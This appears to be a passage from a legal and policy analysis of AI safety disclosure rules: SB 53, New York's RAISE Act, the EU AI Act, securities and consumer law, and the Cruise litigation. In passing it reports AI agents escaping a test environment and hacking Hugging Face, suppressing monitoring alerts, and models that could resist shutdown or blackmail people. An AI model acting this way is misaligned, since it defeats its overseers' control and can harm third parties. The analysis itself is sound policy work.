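|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials | The company or university that sponsors the trial | Partly: designs vary, but the sponsor names the main outcome in advance | The FDA can, from raw data, when a company seeks approval; others see summaries | The FDA, doctors and researchers who combine trials |
| Restaurant hygiene | Government inspectors | Within one county, though inspectors differ in strictness | Only by a new inspection, since kitchens change daily | Diners, owners and inspectors |
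| Bypass surgery | Hospitals report and the state calculates the rates | Yes, with a common adjustment for patients' health | Deaths are easy to check, patients' frailty much less so | Mostly surgeons and hospitals |
| Car emissions | The carmaker, or a laboratory that it pays | Yes | Yes, by anyone with a car and portable equipment | Regulators, tax authorities and buyers |
| Nursing-home staffing | The home itself | Yes | Yes, since payroll records replaced the homes' own estimates | Families and the government |
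| Frontier AI models | Mostly the developer, sometimes with outside testers | No: developers choose many of the tests and the elicitation | Partly: outsiders can test the released model, but rarely the one without safeguards | Mostly the developer, along with regulators and expert readers |

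## What must AI developers now disclose, and what may they not say?

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a plan for finding and managing dangers, and later to publish results that readers can compare with the plan. The rules for drug trials have a similar requirement, but a drug company also needs a regulator's permission before it tests a new drug on patients, whereas an AI developer under SB 53 writes its own plan and can change it afterwards. The law also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, in a system card or anywhere else.

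### What California makes public

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

The law deals only with catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly. The full text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping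 the control of its developer or user. A developer's claims about how its chatbot affects teenagers' mental health, for example, fall outside the law.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a capability dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased models against theft, and the risk that a model used inside the company gets around human oversight. The developer must describe its approach to each topic, but the section sets no minimum standard for any of them. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

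When a developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report, and a system card can serve as one. Smaller frontier developers must state the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a few similar facts, but nothing about safety tests. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to follow the framework.

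This duty covers only assessments that the developer carried out under its own framework. If the framework includes three hacking tests and the developer runs five, it does not have to report the extra two. The developer can summarise the results, and the section does not mention scores, elicitation or the difference between pre-mitigation and post-mitigation results, so a sentence such as "the model stayed below our threshold" might be enough. The duty begins only when the developer makes the model available to others, so a model that stays inside the company needs no transparency report, however capable it is.

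Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must keep the original for five years and, as far as those same concerns permit, describe what kind of information they removed and why. Readers who see a marked redaction at least know that the information exists, whereas in Dye's model they cannot tell whether it does. But leaving a result out of a summary is not a redaction, so these rules do not require the developer to mark the omission.

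### What only officials see

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets. These summaries partly make up for the lack of transparency reports on unreleased models, but the public cannot read them, because the law exempts them from California's public records act and restricts them to officials who need to know.

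All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. These reports are confidential too. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised, combined account of the incidents each year.

Few incidents qualify. A stolen or escaped model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and other harm counts only if a catastrophic risk has materialised. The only category that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to provoke it.

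The weakness of this definition became obvious in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. SB 53 did not cover the hack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called that a mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53.

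### The ban on misleading statements

Frontier developers may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Both rules apply beyond official documents, so a statement in an interview or social media post can break them. The word "misleading" extends the ban to some literally true statements, including selective disclosure of favourable results.

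There is an exception for statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. It does not protect executives who sincerely believe an absurd claim, because their belief is unreasonable. It is more likely to protect a developer whose careful test turned out to be wrong. A court would probably look at what the developer knew when it made the statement, so internal test records would be important evidence.

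| SB 53 rule | Applies to | Who sees the information |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | The public |
| Publish basic facts about each new model | All frontier developers | The public |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments and their results | Large developers | The public |
| Summarise assessments of risk from internal use | Large developers | Office of Emergency Services |
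| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services, or another authority in an emergency |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its management | All frontier developers | Not applicable |
| Make no misleading statements about following the framework | Large developers | Not applicable |
| Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | Large developers | Not applicable |

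The last row leaves an enforcement gap, because the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk binds every frontier developer but the law's own penalty applies only to large ones. The attorney general might still be able to sue a smaller company under California's general law against unlawful business practices.

Only the attorney general can seek the SB 53 penalty, and its size depends on how severe the violation was. The $1 million maximum is small relative to the revenue of the companies that face it, at 0.005% for a developer with $20 billion a year. If the state caught one misleading statement in ten, the expected penalty for making one would be at most $100,000, in addition to the damage to the developer's reputation. A long-running breach might count as many violations, but the law has no rule for counting them.

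### New York and the European Union

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as an attempt to generate evidence about AI risks before governments commit to stricter rules. It notes that the law has already inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it close to California's law. The main differences are in enforcement. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one occurred, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The attorney general can sue over missing reports or false statements, for up to $1 million for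 a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The European Union relies much more on confidential reporting. Its AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, falls into this category. Unlike SB 53, the act directly requires these providers to test their models. They must also reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them.

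A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 fills in the details. A provider that does not sign it must show its compliance with the act in another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, companies send the AI Office their full safety framework and a report on each model that describes the evaluations and includes random samples of test inputs and outputs. They publish only summaries, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A company can therefore argue that it need not publish even a summary.

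| | California | New York (from 2027) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public sees | Safety frameworks and summaries of risk assessments | Safety frameworks and transparency reports | A summary of the training data; under the code, summaries of frameworks and model reports where necessary |
| What only officials see | Summaries of internal-use risks; incident reports | Incident reports | Full frameworks, model reports and incident reports; other documents on request |
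| Misleading statements | Banned in any channel, if about catastrophic risk or the framework | The attorney general can sue over false statements | Fines for misleading answers to the AI Office; consumer law for claims to the public |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For the developer with $20 billion in revenue, the European maximum is $600 million. The AI Office has been able to impose such fines since August 2026. It also receives enough detail to notice an unsupported inference in a model report, which few readers of a Californian summary could do. But outsiders have less to check, so a journalist in Europe who doubts a developer's safety claim depends on the AI Office to share the doubt and act on it.

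### Could Washington override the states?

A federal law could displace SB 53 and the RAISE Act. President Trump has opposed slowing AI development, and in 2025 he signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The order cannot repeal a state statute, but it told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for Congress to pass a national standard. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. It also lets California accept compliance with an equally strict federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own.

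State activity increased in the autumn of 2026. Newsom signed two more bills on AI safeguards and ordered research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents. In late September, Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed voluntary safety standards. On 10 November, Ziosi and colleagues still treated SB 53 as a working law that California was learning to implement, and described the federal government as grappling with similar questions.

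### A dispute over one ambiguous commitment

The first public accusation under SB 53 came six weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first that the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity risk under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. In the introduction to the system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI says it was "activating the associated safeguards" although it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold.

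The Midas Project, a watchdog group, thought some of the safeguards were missing. It read the framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment for any model with High cyber risk. These are meant to catch a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The group's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* treats the case as one of several in which a company set aside a commitment that conflicted with releasing a model.

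OpenAI denied breaking the law, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous". It said it had tried to clarify the wording by explaining in the system card that the extra safeguards were necessary only when High cyber risk occurred together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It also said that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy, citing indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts.

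Critics disputed both parts of OpenAI's defence. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any doubtful wording before the release. It also doubted the finding on autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so its defence rested partly on an uncertain test result.

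If OpenAI broke its framework, that alone violates SB 53, and the good-faith exception does not apply because it covers only statements. A court would have to decide what the ambiguous framework meant. In contract law, courts often interpret an ambiguous clause against whoever wrote it, but SB 53 has no such rule for safety frameworks. If OpenAI is instead accused of misleading people about its compliance, it could use the exception by showing that its reading of the framework was sincere and reasonable, which is easier when the framework is ambiguous.

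SB 53 penalises developers for breaking their promises, which gives them a reason to make vague ones. Suppose one developer promises to "add continuous monitoring if the model scores above 60 on our hacking test" and another promises to "consider additional monitoring where appropriate". Both models score 65 and neither developer adds monitoring. The first has broken its framework and may have to pay up to $1 million. The second has probably done nothing wrong, although its customers are just as exposed.

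OpenAI could have reduced its legal risk by changing the framework, publishing a justification, and releasing the model under the new terms. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the possible violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. Developers choose their own safety plan, may change it, and only have to follow it and describe it honestly. Johnston's criticism of OpenAI is fair if his reading of the framework is right, but it applies at least as much to SB 53.

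The Midas Project could not sue OpenAI under SB 53, since only the attorney general can. His office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws and would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. OpenAI's safeguards came into question again in July, after its models had broken out of their test environment. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) reports that some experts doubted the company had properly implemented its protections against misalignment for models in large-scale internal use.

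### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California did act against OpenAI that autumn over the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served the company with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, on 30 September. His office's announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), describes a broader inquiry into OpenAI's cybersecurity incidents and does not mention SB 53. Singh reported in *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* that the Federal Trade Commission was also investigating several AI developers and that attorneys general from 15 states, led by Iowa's, wanted information about the attack.

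California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of dangerous conduct and misleading statements. OpenAI had assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, in environments they could not escape. The complaint alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

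The complaint also concerns what OpenAI left out. OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. If both figures count the same kind of event, OpenAI disclosed about a third of them. That would be selective disclosure if OpenAI let readers believe the list was complete. Bonta's office thinks there may be more incidents and says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted messages.

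OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports about the problem, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He objected that the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

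The lawsuit does not appear to seek penalties under SB 53. The complaint's title page cites two older laws, on unfair competition and on public nuisance (conduct that interferes with rights the whole community shares). The state is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI entities it is suing, the amount set by the unfair competition law. SB 53 could still be relevant, because the unfair competition law covers any unlawful business practice, including a breach of another statute. No SB 53 penalty against any developer, including OpenAI, was publicly known by mid-November 2026.

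The older laws have practical advantages for the state. They do not require a risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and a court can order the company to change its practices and give up profits as well as pay penalties. The penalty may also exceed the $400,000 that would result from counting each of 80 incidents once against both entities, because courts can count a misleading statement many times when it reached many people. In an earlier California case about misleading marketing of surgical mesh, Johnson & Johnson had to pay over $300 million at $1,250 per violation.

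### Does liability teach companies to keep quiet?

Critics often object that laws against misleading safety claims punish companies for talking, so lawyers may advise developers to say as little as possible about catastrophic risk. Zatini and colleagues found that European companies required to report on sustainability did make fewer claims, but nobody knows how many of the missing claims were true. Losing true claims could be worse in AI, because developers often learn about a new danger before anyone else.

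The case against OpenAI gives the objection some support, because it shows lawyers at other developers that a candid research report can end up in a complaint. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which it had made for nearly a decade, as evidence that the attack was foreseeable. The complaint also refers to OpenAI's report in October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and to the company's later research on why more capable models are harder to supervise.

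It matters, though, which kind of liability creates the risk. Imagine that a developer is considering three statements about its tests:

- "We test our models under constant oversight."
- "We monitor most tests, but agents have escaped without our noticing."
- Nothing at all.

If agents have escaped unnoticed, the first statement risks breaking a ban on misleading claims. The second statement is true, so it complies with the ban, but it could help prove that the developer tested its models carelessly. A developer can avoid both risks by saying nothing. The ban mainly discourages developers from offering reassurance, while liability for the harm itself discourages them from admitting failures. Repealing SB 53's ban would therefore do little to make developers more candid about their failures.

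Supporters of SB 53 can also answer that a large developer cannot stay silent on everything. It must publish its framework and summaries of its risk assessments, and the good-faith exception protects reasonable statements that turn out to be wrong. This reply is strong for tests that the framework covers but weak for everything else, including most dangers that nobody foresaw when the framework was written. Smaller frontier developers do not have to publish any risk assessments, so silence remains legal and safe for them.

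Confidential reporting could bring out some of what developers will not say publicly. OpenAI disclosed three times as many incidents to investigators as to the public, though the investigators' power to demand answers probably mattered more than their discretion. SB 53 keeps incident reports out of the public records but does not bar the attorney general from using them against developers. Barring such use might make the reports franker, but it would also protect careless developers from the consequences of their own admissions.

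### Free speech and trade secrets

Elon Musk's company xAI raised different objections in December 2025 to another Californian law, AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish high-level summaries of their training data. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that its datasets are valuable because they are not public. It claimed that the law takes its property, violating the Fifth Amendment, and compels it to speak, violating the First.

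AB 2013 does not concern safety tests, but Sokhansanj points out in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI that the same arguments could be used against future transparency laws. He also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic published their summaries instead of suing. In March 2026 a federal court in California declined to suspend AB 2013 while xAI's case continues, but it did not make a final decision on whether the law is constitutional. xAI appealed. Simpson reports in *xAI v. Bonta* that xAI also sued over Colorado's AI Act in April.

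The trade-secret argument is weaker against SB 53 than against AB 2013, because SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from the documents they publish under it, while AB 2013 has no general exception for them. A test result also reveals less about how a developer built its model than a description of the training data does. A competitor who learns that a model solved 40% of a set of hacking tasks still does not know how to build a model that can do the same. However, a developer could redact an embarrassing result by calling it a trade secret, and SB 53 does not require any official to review the redactions.

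The free-speech argument is more serious, and its strength depends on the duty. American courts usually let governments require companies to disclose purely factual, uncontroversial information about their products, under a standard the Supreme Court set in 1985 in *Zauderer*, a case about lawyers' advertising. They are much stricter when a law makes a company express an opinion. In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California sided with X, Musk's social media company, against a state law that required platforms to report how they define and handle hate speech and disinformation. The court thought the law probably violated the First Amendment because it forced companies to take positions on controversial subjects.

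By that reasoning, a duty to publish test results is fairly safe, because a score is a fact about a product. A duty to describe how the company thinks about catastrophic risk looks more like the law that X defeated, since people disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is and what would cause one. California could reply that SB 53 only requires a developer to publish its plan and follow it, not to believe in any particular danger.

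The ban on misleading statements is easier to defend when it applies to advertising, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. But SB 53 covers any statement about catastrophic risk, including those that are not obviously advertising, such as an executive's essay on the future of AI. A court might give that essay more protection than a system card, even if both contain the same reassuring sentence.

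## How does disclosing safety results differ from disclosing to investors?

American companies have been liable for misleading investors since the 1930s, when Congress passed two securities laws after the crash of 1929. Some lawyers and researchers think these laws could also keep AI developers honest about safety, now that Anthropic and the owner of xAI have sold shares to the public. Securities law has features that AI safety reporting lacks, such as audited accounts and injured parties with a strong reason to sue. But it protects people who buy shares, and they can have little interest in facts that are very important to everyone else.

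### What investors have to prove

Most investor lawsuits over misleading statements use Rule 10b-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that regulates American stock markets. Investors have to show:

- The company made a false or misleading statement about a material fact, meaning one that a reasonable investor would think significantly changes the total mix of information.
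- It knew that the statement was misleading or was reckless about it. Lawyers call this state of mind scienter.
- The statement was connected with the purchase or sale of a security.
- The investors relied on it.
- They lost money, and the misleading statement caused the loss.

Reliance is often the easiest element for investors to prove, because courts presume that the price of a heavily traded share reflects the company's public statements, so a buyer need not have read them. Intent is much harder to prove, because investors must present strong evidence of it before they can demand the company's internal documents.

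A company can usually stay silent without breaking Rule 10b-5, the securities fraud rule. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the rule covers half-truths but not pure omissions. A developer that never mentions deception tests has therefore not broken it. But a developer may have broken it by reporting three tests in which its model failed to hack the target and hiding a fourth in which it succeeded.

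Vague optimism is usually safe too, because courts dismiss it as puffery, the kind of boast that no reasonable investor relies on. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), partners at the law firm Cooley, write in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* that courts often treat general statements about safety and responsible governance this way. A company therefore takes much less legal risk by saying "We take safety seriously" than by saying "outside experts tested every model".

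A 1995 law also protects a company's plans and predictions if the company identifies them as such and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if investors cannot prove that the speaker knew they were false. It does not protect claims about the past or present, such as "we tested this model for three months".

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to pace the training and release of AI systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they are safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The 1995 protection excludes statements made in connection with a company's first public sale of shares, so it might not apply to this promise. Even if the protection doesn't apply, a rushed release a year later would not prove that the promise was misleading when Amodei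 made it.

### A danger that investors can ignore

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion learns from a safety test that its new model could help terrorists make a pathogen. Releasing the model would add a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people, or 100 expected deaths a year. If the attack would also bankrupt the developer, its shareholders' expected loss is $1 trillion ÷ 10,000, or $100 million a year. This is 0.01% of the company's value, and shares in large companies often move 1% in a day.

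American courts judge whether an uncertain event is material by weighing its probability against its magnitude for the company. A court could therefore find that a test result showing a risk of a mass-casualty attack was immaterial to investors, even though almost anyone in the public would want to know it. The difference arises because shareholders cannot lose more than they invested. If the attack killed ten million people instead of one million, the expected deaths would rise tenfold, but the shareholders' expected loss would stay the same.

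The result could still be material because courts use no fixed numerical threshold, and investors might worry about what would happen if it leaked. If there was a 10% chance of a leak, and the scandal would cost the company 5% of its value, the expected loss would be $5 billion, fifty times the expected loss from the attack itself. But on this reasoning, whether the result is material depends on how likely outsiders are to discover it, so a developer that keeps secrets well would have less to disclose to investors.

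The two kinds of disclosure also differ in how they work:

| | Disclosure to investors | Disclosure of safety results |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | People who buy or hold the company's shares | The public, customers, researchers and officials |
| What counts as material | What would matter to a decision to invest | What bears on the danger to anyone; in California, only catastrophic risk |
| Who is harmed by a misleading statement | Shareholders, who lose money | Possibly people who never dealt with the company |
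| Timing | Every quarter, and within days of certain events | Mostly when the developer releases a model |
| Standard measures | Shared accounting rules | Few: developers choose many of their own tests |
| Outside checks | An independent auditor examines the yearly accounts | Rarely required |
| Who can sue | Shareholders and the SEC | Under California's and New York's AI laws, the attorney general |

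Auditing helps less with safety claims than the table might suggest. An auditor checks a company's accounts but does not test what the company says about its models, even when both appear in the same annual report.

### "Level 4" and "fully driverless"

*Shamoon v. General Motors* shows which safety claims a court can test. GM's shareholders claimed that GM and its driverless taxi subsidiary, Cruise, had misled them about both the technology and an accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A car with a human driver had hit a pedestrian and thrown her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which hit her, stopped, and then drove on, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet.

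In March 2025 Judge Shalina Kumar decided which claims could proceed (*In re General Motors Company Securities Litigation*, FindLaw). She did not decide whether anyone committed fraud, because at that stage a court assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true.

| What the companies said | How the court understood it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The cars were "fully driverless" | Nobody sat in the car ready to take over | Dismissed, because this was true |
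| They ran with "the human out of the loop" | Possibly that no human was involved at all | Plausibly false, but dismissed for lack of evidence that the speaker knew |
| They had "Level 4" autonomy | They met a published engineering standard | Allowed against Cruise and two of its executives |
| They were "safer than a human driver" | They behaved more safely and had better results | Dismissed for lack of data on human drivers |
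| The taxi stopped after hitting the pedestrian | It did not drive on | Allowed against Cruise and its chief executive |

GM had repeatedly explained that "fully driverless" meant there was no driver in the vehicle, and both Cruise and the press had mentioned the staff who helped the cars remotely. The shareholders alleged that Cruise had 1.5 workers for every car and that they stepped in every 2.5 to 5 miles. Even if this was true, it did not contradict the "fully driverless" claim, since none of these workers sat in the car.

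"Level 4" comes from a classification by SAE, an engineering society. Two requirements for Level 4 decided the issue. The system must do all the driving in the conditions it is designed for, and when something goes wrong it must bring the car to a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The shareholders alleged that remote workers directed the cars 2–4% of the time, and that cars often stalled in traffic, blocked emergency vehicles and had to be fetched. If true, these allegations would make "Level 4" false. The evidence about remote workers was useless against "fully driverless" but strong against "Level 4", because "Level 4" had a written definition to compare it with.

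A definition helped show that the statement was false, but not who knew it was false. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and its chief operating officer received monthly reports on how often remote workers intervened, so the court could infer that they at least recklessly disregarded the truth. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, had also called the cars Level 4. She attended Cruise's board meetings and received updates on the technology, but the court dismissed the claim against her because nothing showed that she had seen the information about interventions. Executives are therefore hard to sue if they never see bad test results.

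Some AI laws could make a company's claim of ignorance less convincing. Connecticut's recent S.B. 5 requires large frontier developers to give their officers and directors quarterly summaries of internal reports of catastrophic risk. Pao and colleagues expect investors could use these summaries to argue that a company knew its public statements were false.

The shareholders' challenge to the claim "safer than a human driver" failed because they gave no figure for how often human drivers hit children, and the court refused to guess. They had calculated that if all drivers crashed at Cruise's rate, cars would hit children over 27 times a day. An AI developer's claim that its new model is "safer than the last one" would be equally hard to challenge, because outsiders would need comparable results for both models, and often only the developer has them.

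### What Cruise said about the accident

After the crash, Cruise gave journalists a video that ended before the taxi dragged the pedestrian, and told them the taxi had stopped immediately. Nobody disputed in court that this was misleading. The parties argued mainly about intent, and the best evidence was a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise had released. According to the report, Vogt had insisted on approving the "final cut" of any video, and he and other executives did not change their account after learning about the dragging.

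Pao and colleagues write that the court used Cruise's regulatory record as a benchmark for its public statements, and that the gaps between the two supported the claims of both falsity and intent. This goes further than the opinion, in which falsity was undisputed and the evidence of intent came mainly from Quinn Emanuel's report.

Cruise's dealings with regulators did support that evidence. The company had told some regulators the truth while withholding the full video from others, and it told the public only when California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its permit. The court saw no legitimate reason for this. Pao and colleagues' practical advice is still sound, because a report to a regulator can show what a company knew when it said something else in public. Incident reports under the new AI laws could provide the same kind of evidence.

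In February 2026 the judge dismissed the remaining claims against GM and its executives, according to GM's lawyers in Paul, Weiss' *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026). Law360's *Shamoon, et al v. General Motors Company et al* reports that the shareholders have since asked the court to let them proceed as a class. GM's shares had fallen by about 2% to 5% after each of three disclosures about the accident and Cruise's technology. If the shareholders win, the money will go to them, and the pedestrian would have to bring her own claim under a different body of law.

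### What defined terms would do for AI safety

AI safety has few standard terms like "Level 4". For example, OpenAI defines its "High" rating for cybersecurity risk in its own safety framework, which it can rewrite.

Today, a developer that gave its model a single attempt in a chat window can say that it "tested the model's hacking ability", and a court would struggle to find anything untrue in that. A standards body could define a "full-strength hacking test" as one in which testers remove the model's safeguards, give it a command line and let it attempt each task 50 times. If the developer then claimed to have run such a test, the claim would be false, and anyone suing the developer could prove it from the test logs.

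However, companies may avoid the defined terms. Pao and colleagues advise that plain, non-technical language is safer in public statements because it is harder to measure against a definition. They also suggest watching for words such as "all", "every" and "fully", which can turn a general message into a testable claim. This is sensible legal advice, but safety claims would become vaguer if every developer followed it. A standard vocabulary would be much more effective if the law required developers to use it in their reports.

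### AI washing is mostly about something else

Companies engage in AI washing when they exaggerate their use of AI or what their AI can do. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) distinguishes six types. Four exaggerate a company's technology, for example by relabelling ordinary software as AI. The other two, which relate more closely to safety, are hiding risks or known failures and advertising "responsible AI" without any controls to support the claim.

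The SEC's best-known cases have concerned technology, not safety:

- In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay $400,000 in total over false claims about their use of AI.
- In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors about its AI for taking drive-through orders, which needed human help with most of them.
- In April 2025 it sued the founder of Nate, a shopping app that had raised more than $42 million. The SEC alleged that contract workers were completing purchases that he said the app's AI handled.

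Investors' own lawsuits are often about similar subjects. Alston & Bird (2025), a law firm, describes one case in which former employees said the company relied on manual computations that took 100 IT staff to maintain.

These lawsuits are few, and their number may have stopped growing quickly. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, counted 7 securities class actions over AI claims in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 12 in the part of 2025 they covered, and called the growth nearly exponential. The consultancy Cornerstone Research later found 16 for the whole of 2025, which by its own count was 129% more than in 2023 but only 7% more than in 2024.

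Cases about exaggerated technology are also a poor precedent for cases about safety claims, because an AI developer that plays down its model's hacking ability is understating what its technology can do. Investors might be pleased to learn that the model is more capable than they thought, and would then have no loss to sue over. They would lose money mainly if the news brought new regulation or drove customers away.

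### Consumer law requires evidence first

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, has less to prove than investors do. A statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, which here means likely to affect what they buy or how they use it. The FTC does not need to show that the company intended to mislead anyone or that anyone lost money.

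A company must also have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. How much evidence it needs depends partly on how much harm a false claim would do. If it says that "tests prove" something, it must have those tests.

GM's shareholders lost their challenge to the claim "safer than a human driver" because they had no comparison data. Under the FTC's rule, the question would have been whether the company had such data when it made the claim. Similarly, a developer that advertises a model as unable to help novices make biological weapons should already have tests good enough to support that claim.

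The FTC has applied the rule to AI test results. In 2025 it brought a case against Workado, which advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the tool had been built for academic writing, and independent testing found it only 53% accurate on general text. The case ended with an order that forbids Workado from making such claims without evidence. FTC cases often end in such orders, and a company that breaks one can face heavy fines.

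Under consumer law, the FTC presumes that safety claims matter to people who buy or use a product, but those people may not care about a danger to strangers when they choose one. Consumers also cannot sue under the FTC Act, although many state laws let them bring similar claims. SB 53's ban on misleading statements resembles consumer law more than securities law because it requires neither intent nor financial loss, but it protects the public from catastrophic risk, whether or not they are customers.

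### Would stock-market listings be enough?

Four of the leading American AI developers are now listed or belong to listed companies. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, have been listed for many years. xAI's parent, SpaceX, listed in June 2026. Anthropic followed on 19 November, raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI has filed confidentially for a listing but postponed it to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

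*The LLM Public Offering* (Jia, 2026) argues that SEC rules already require much of what AI developers should disclose. Before a company first sells shares to the public, it must file a registration statement (Form S-1) that describes the main risks to investors and includes any material fact needed to keep the rest from being misleading. Buyers of the shares can hold the company liable for a material error in the statement, even an honest one. The SEC has no rules specific to AI risks, but Jia thinks it can set standards by questioning companies about their filings.

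Strauss and colleagues also want to begin AI oversight with the SEC, because courts, investors and legislators already understand its system. Their model is a 2023 rule that requires listed companies to report a material cyberattack within four business days and to describe each year how they manage such risks. They conclude that companies now report attacks faster and in a form that is easier to compare, and propose similar rules for AI incidents.

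Anthropic's S-1 gives this argument some support. It devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing. Anthropic acknowledges in the filing that AI models could resist being shut down or blackmail people. Mint's *Anthropic warns of 'catastrophic threat to humanity'* reports that the company also admits that much of its evidence on how fast AI is accelerating its own research comes from lagging indicators. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that Anthropic warns the damage from a catastrophe could be too large to insure.

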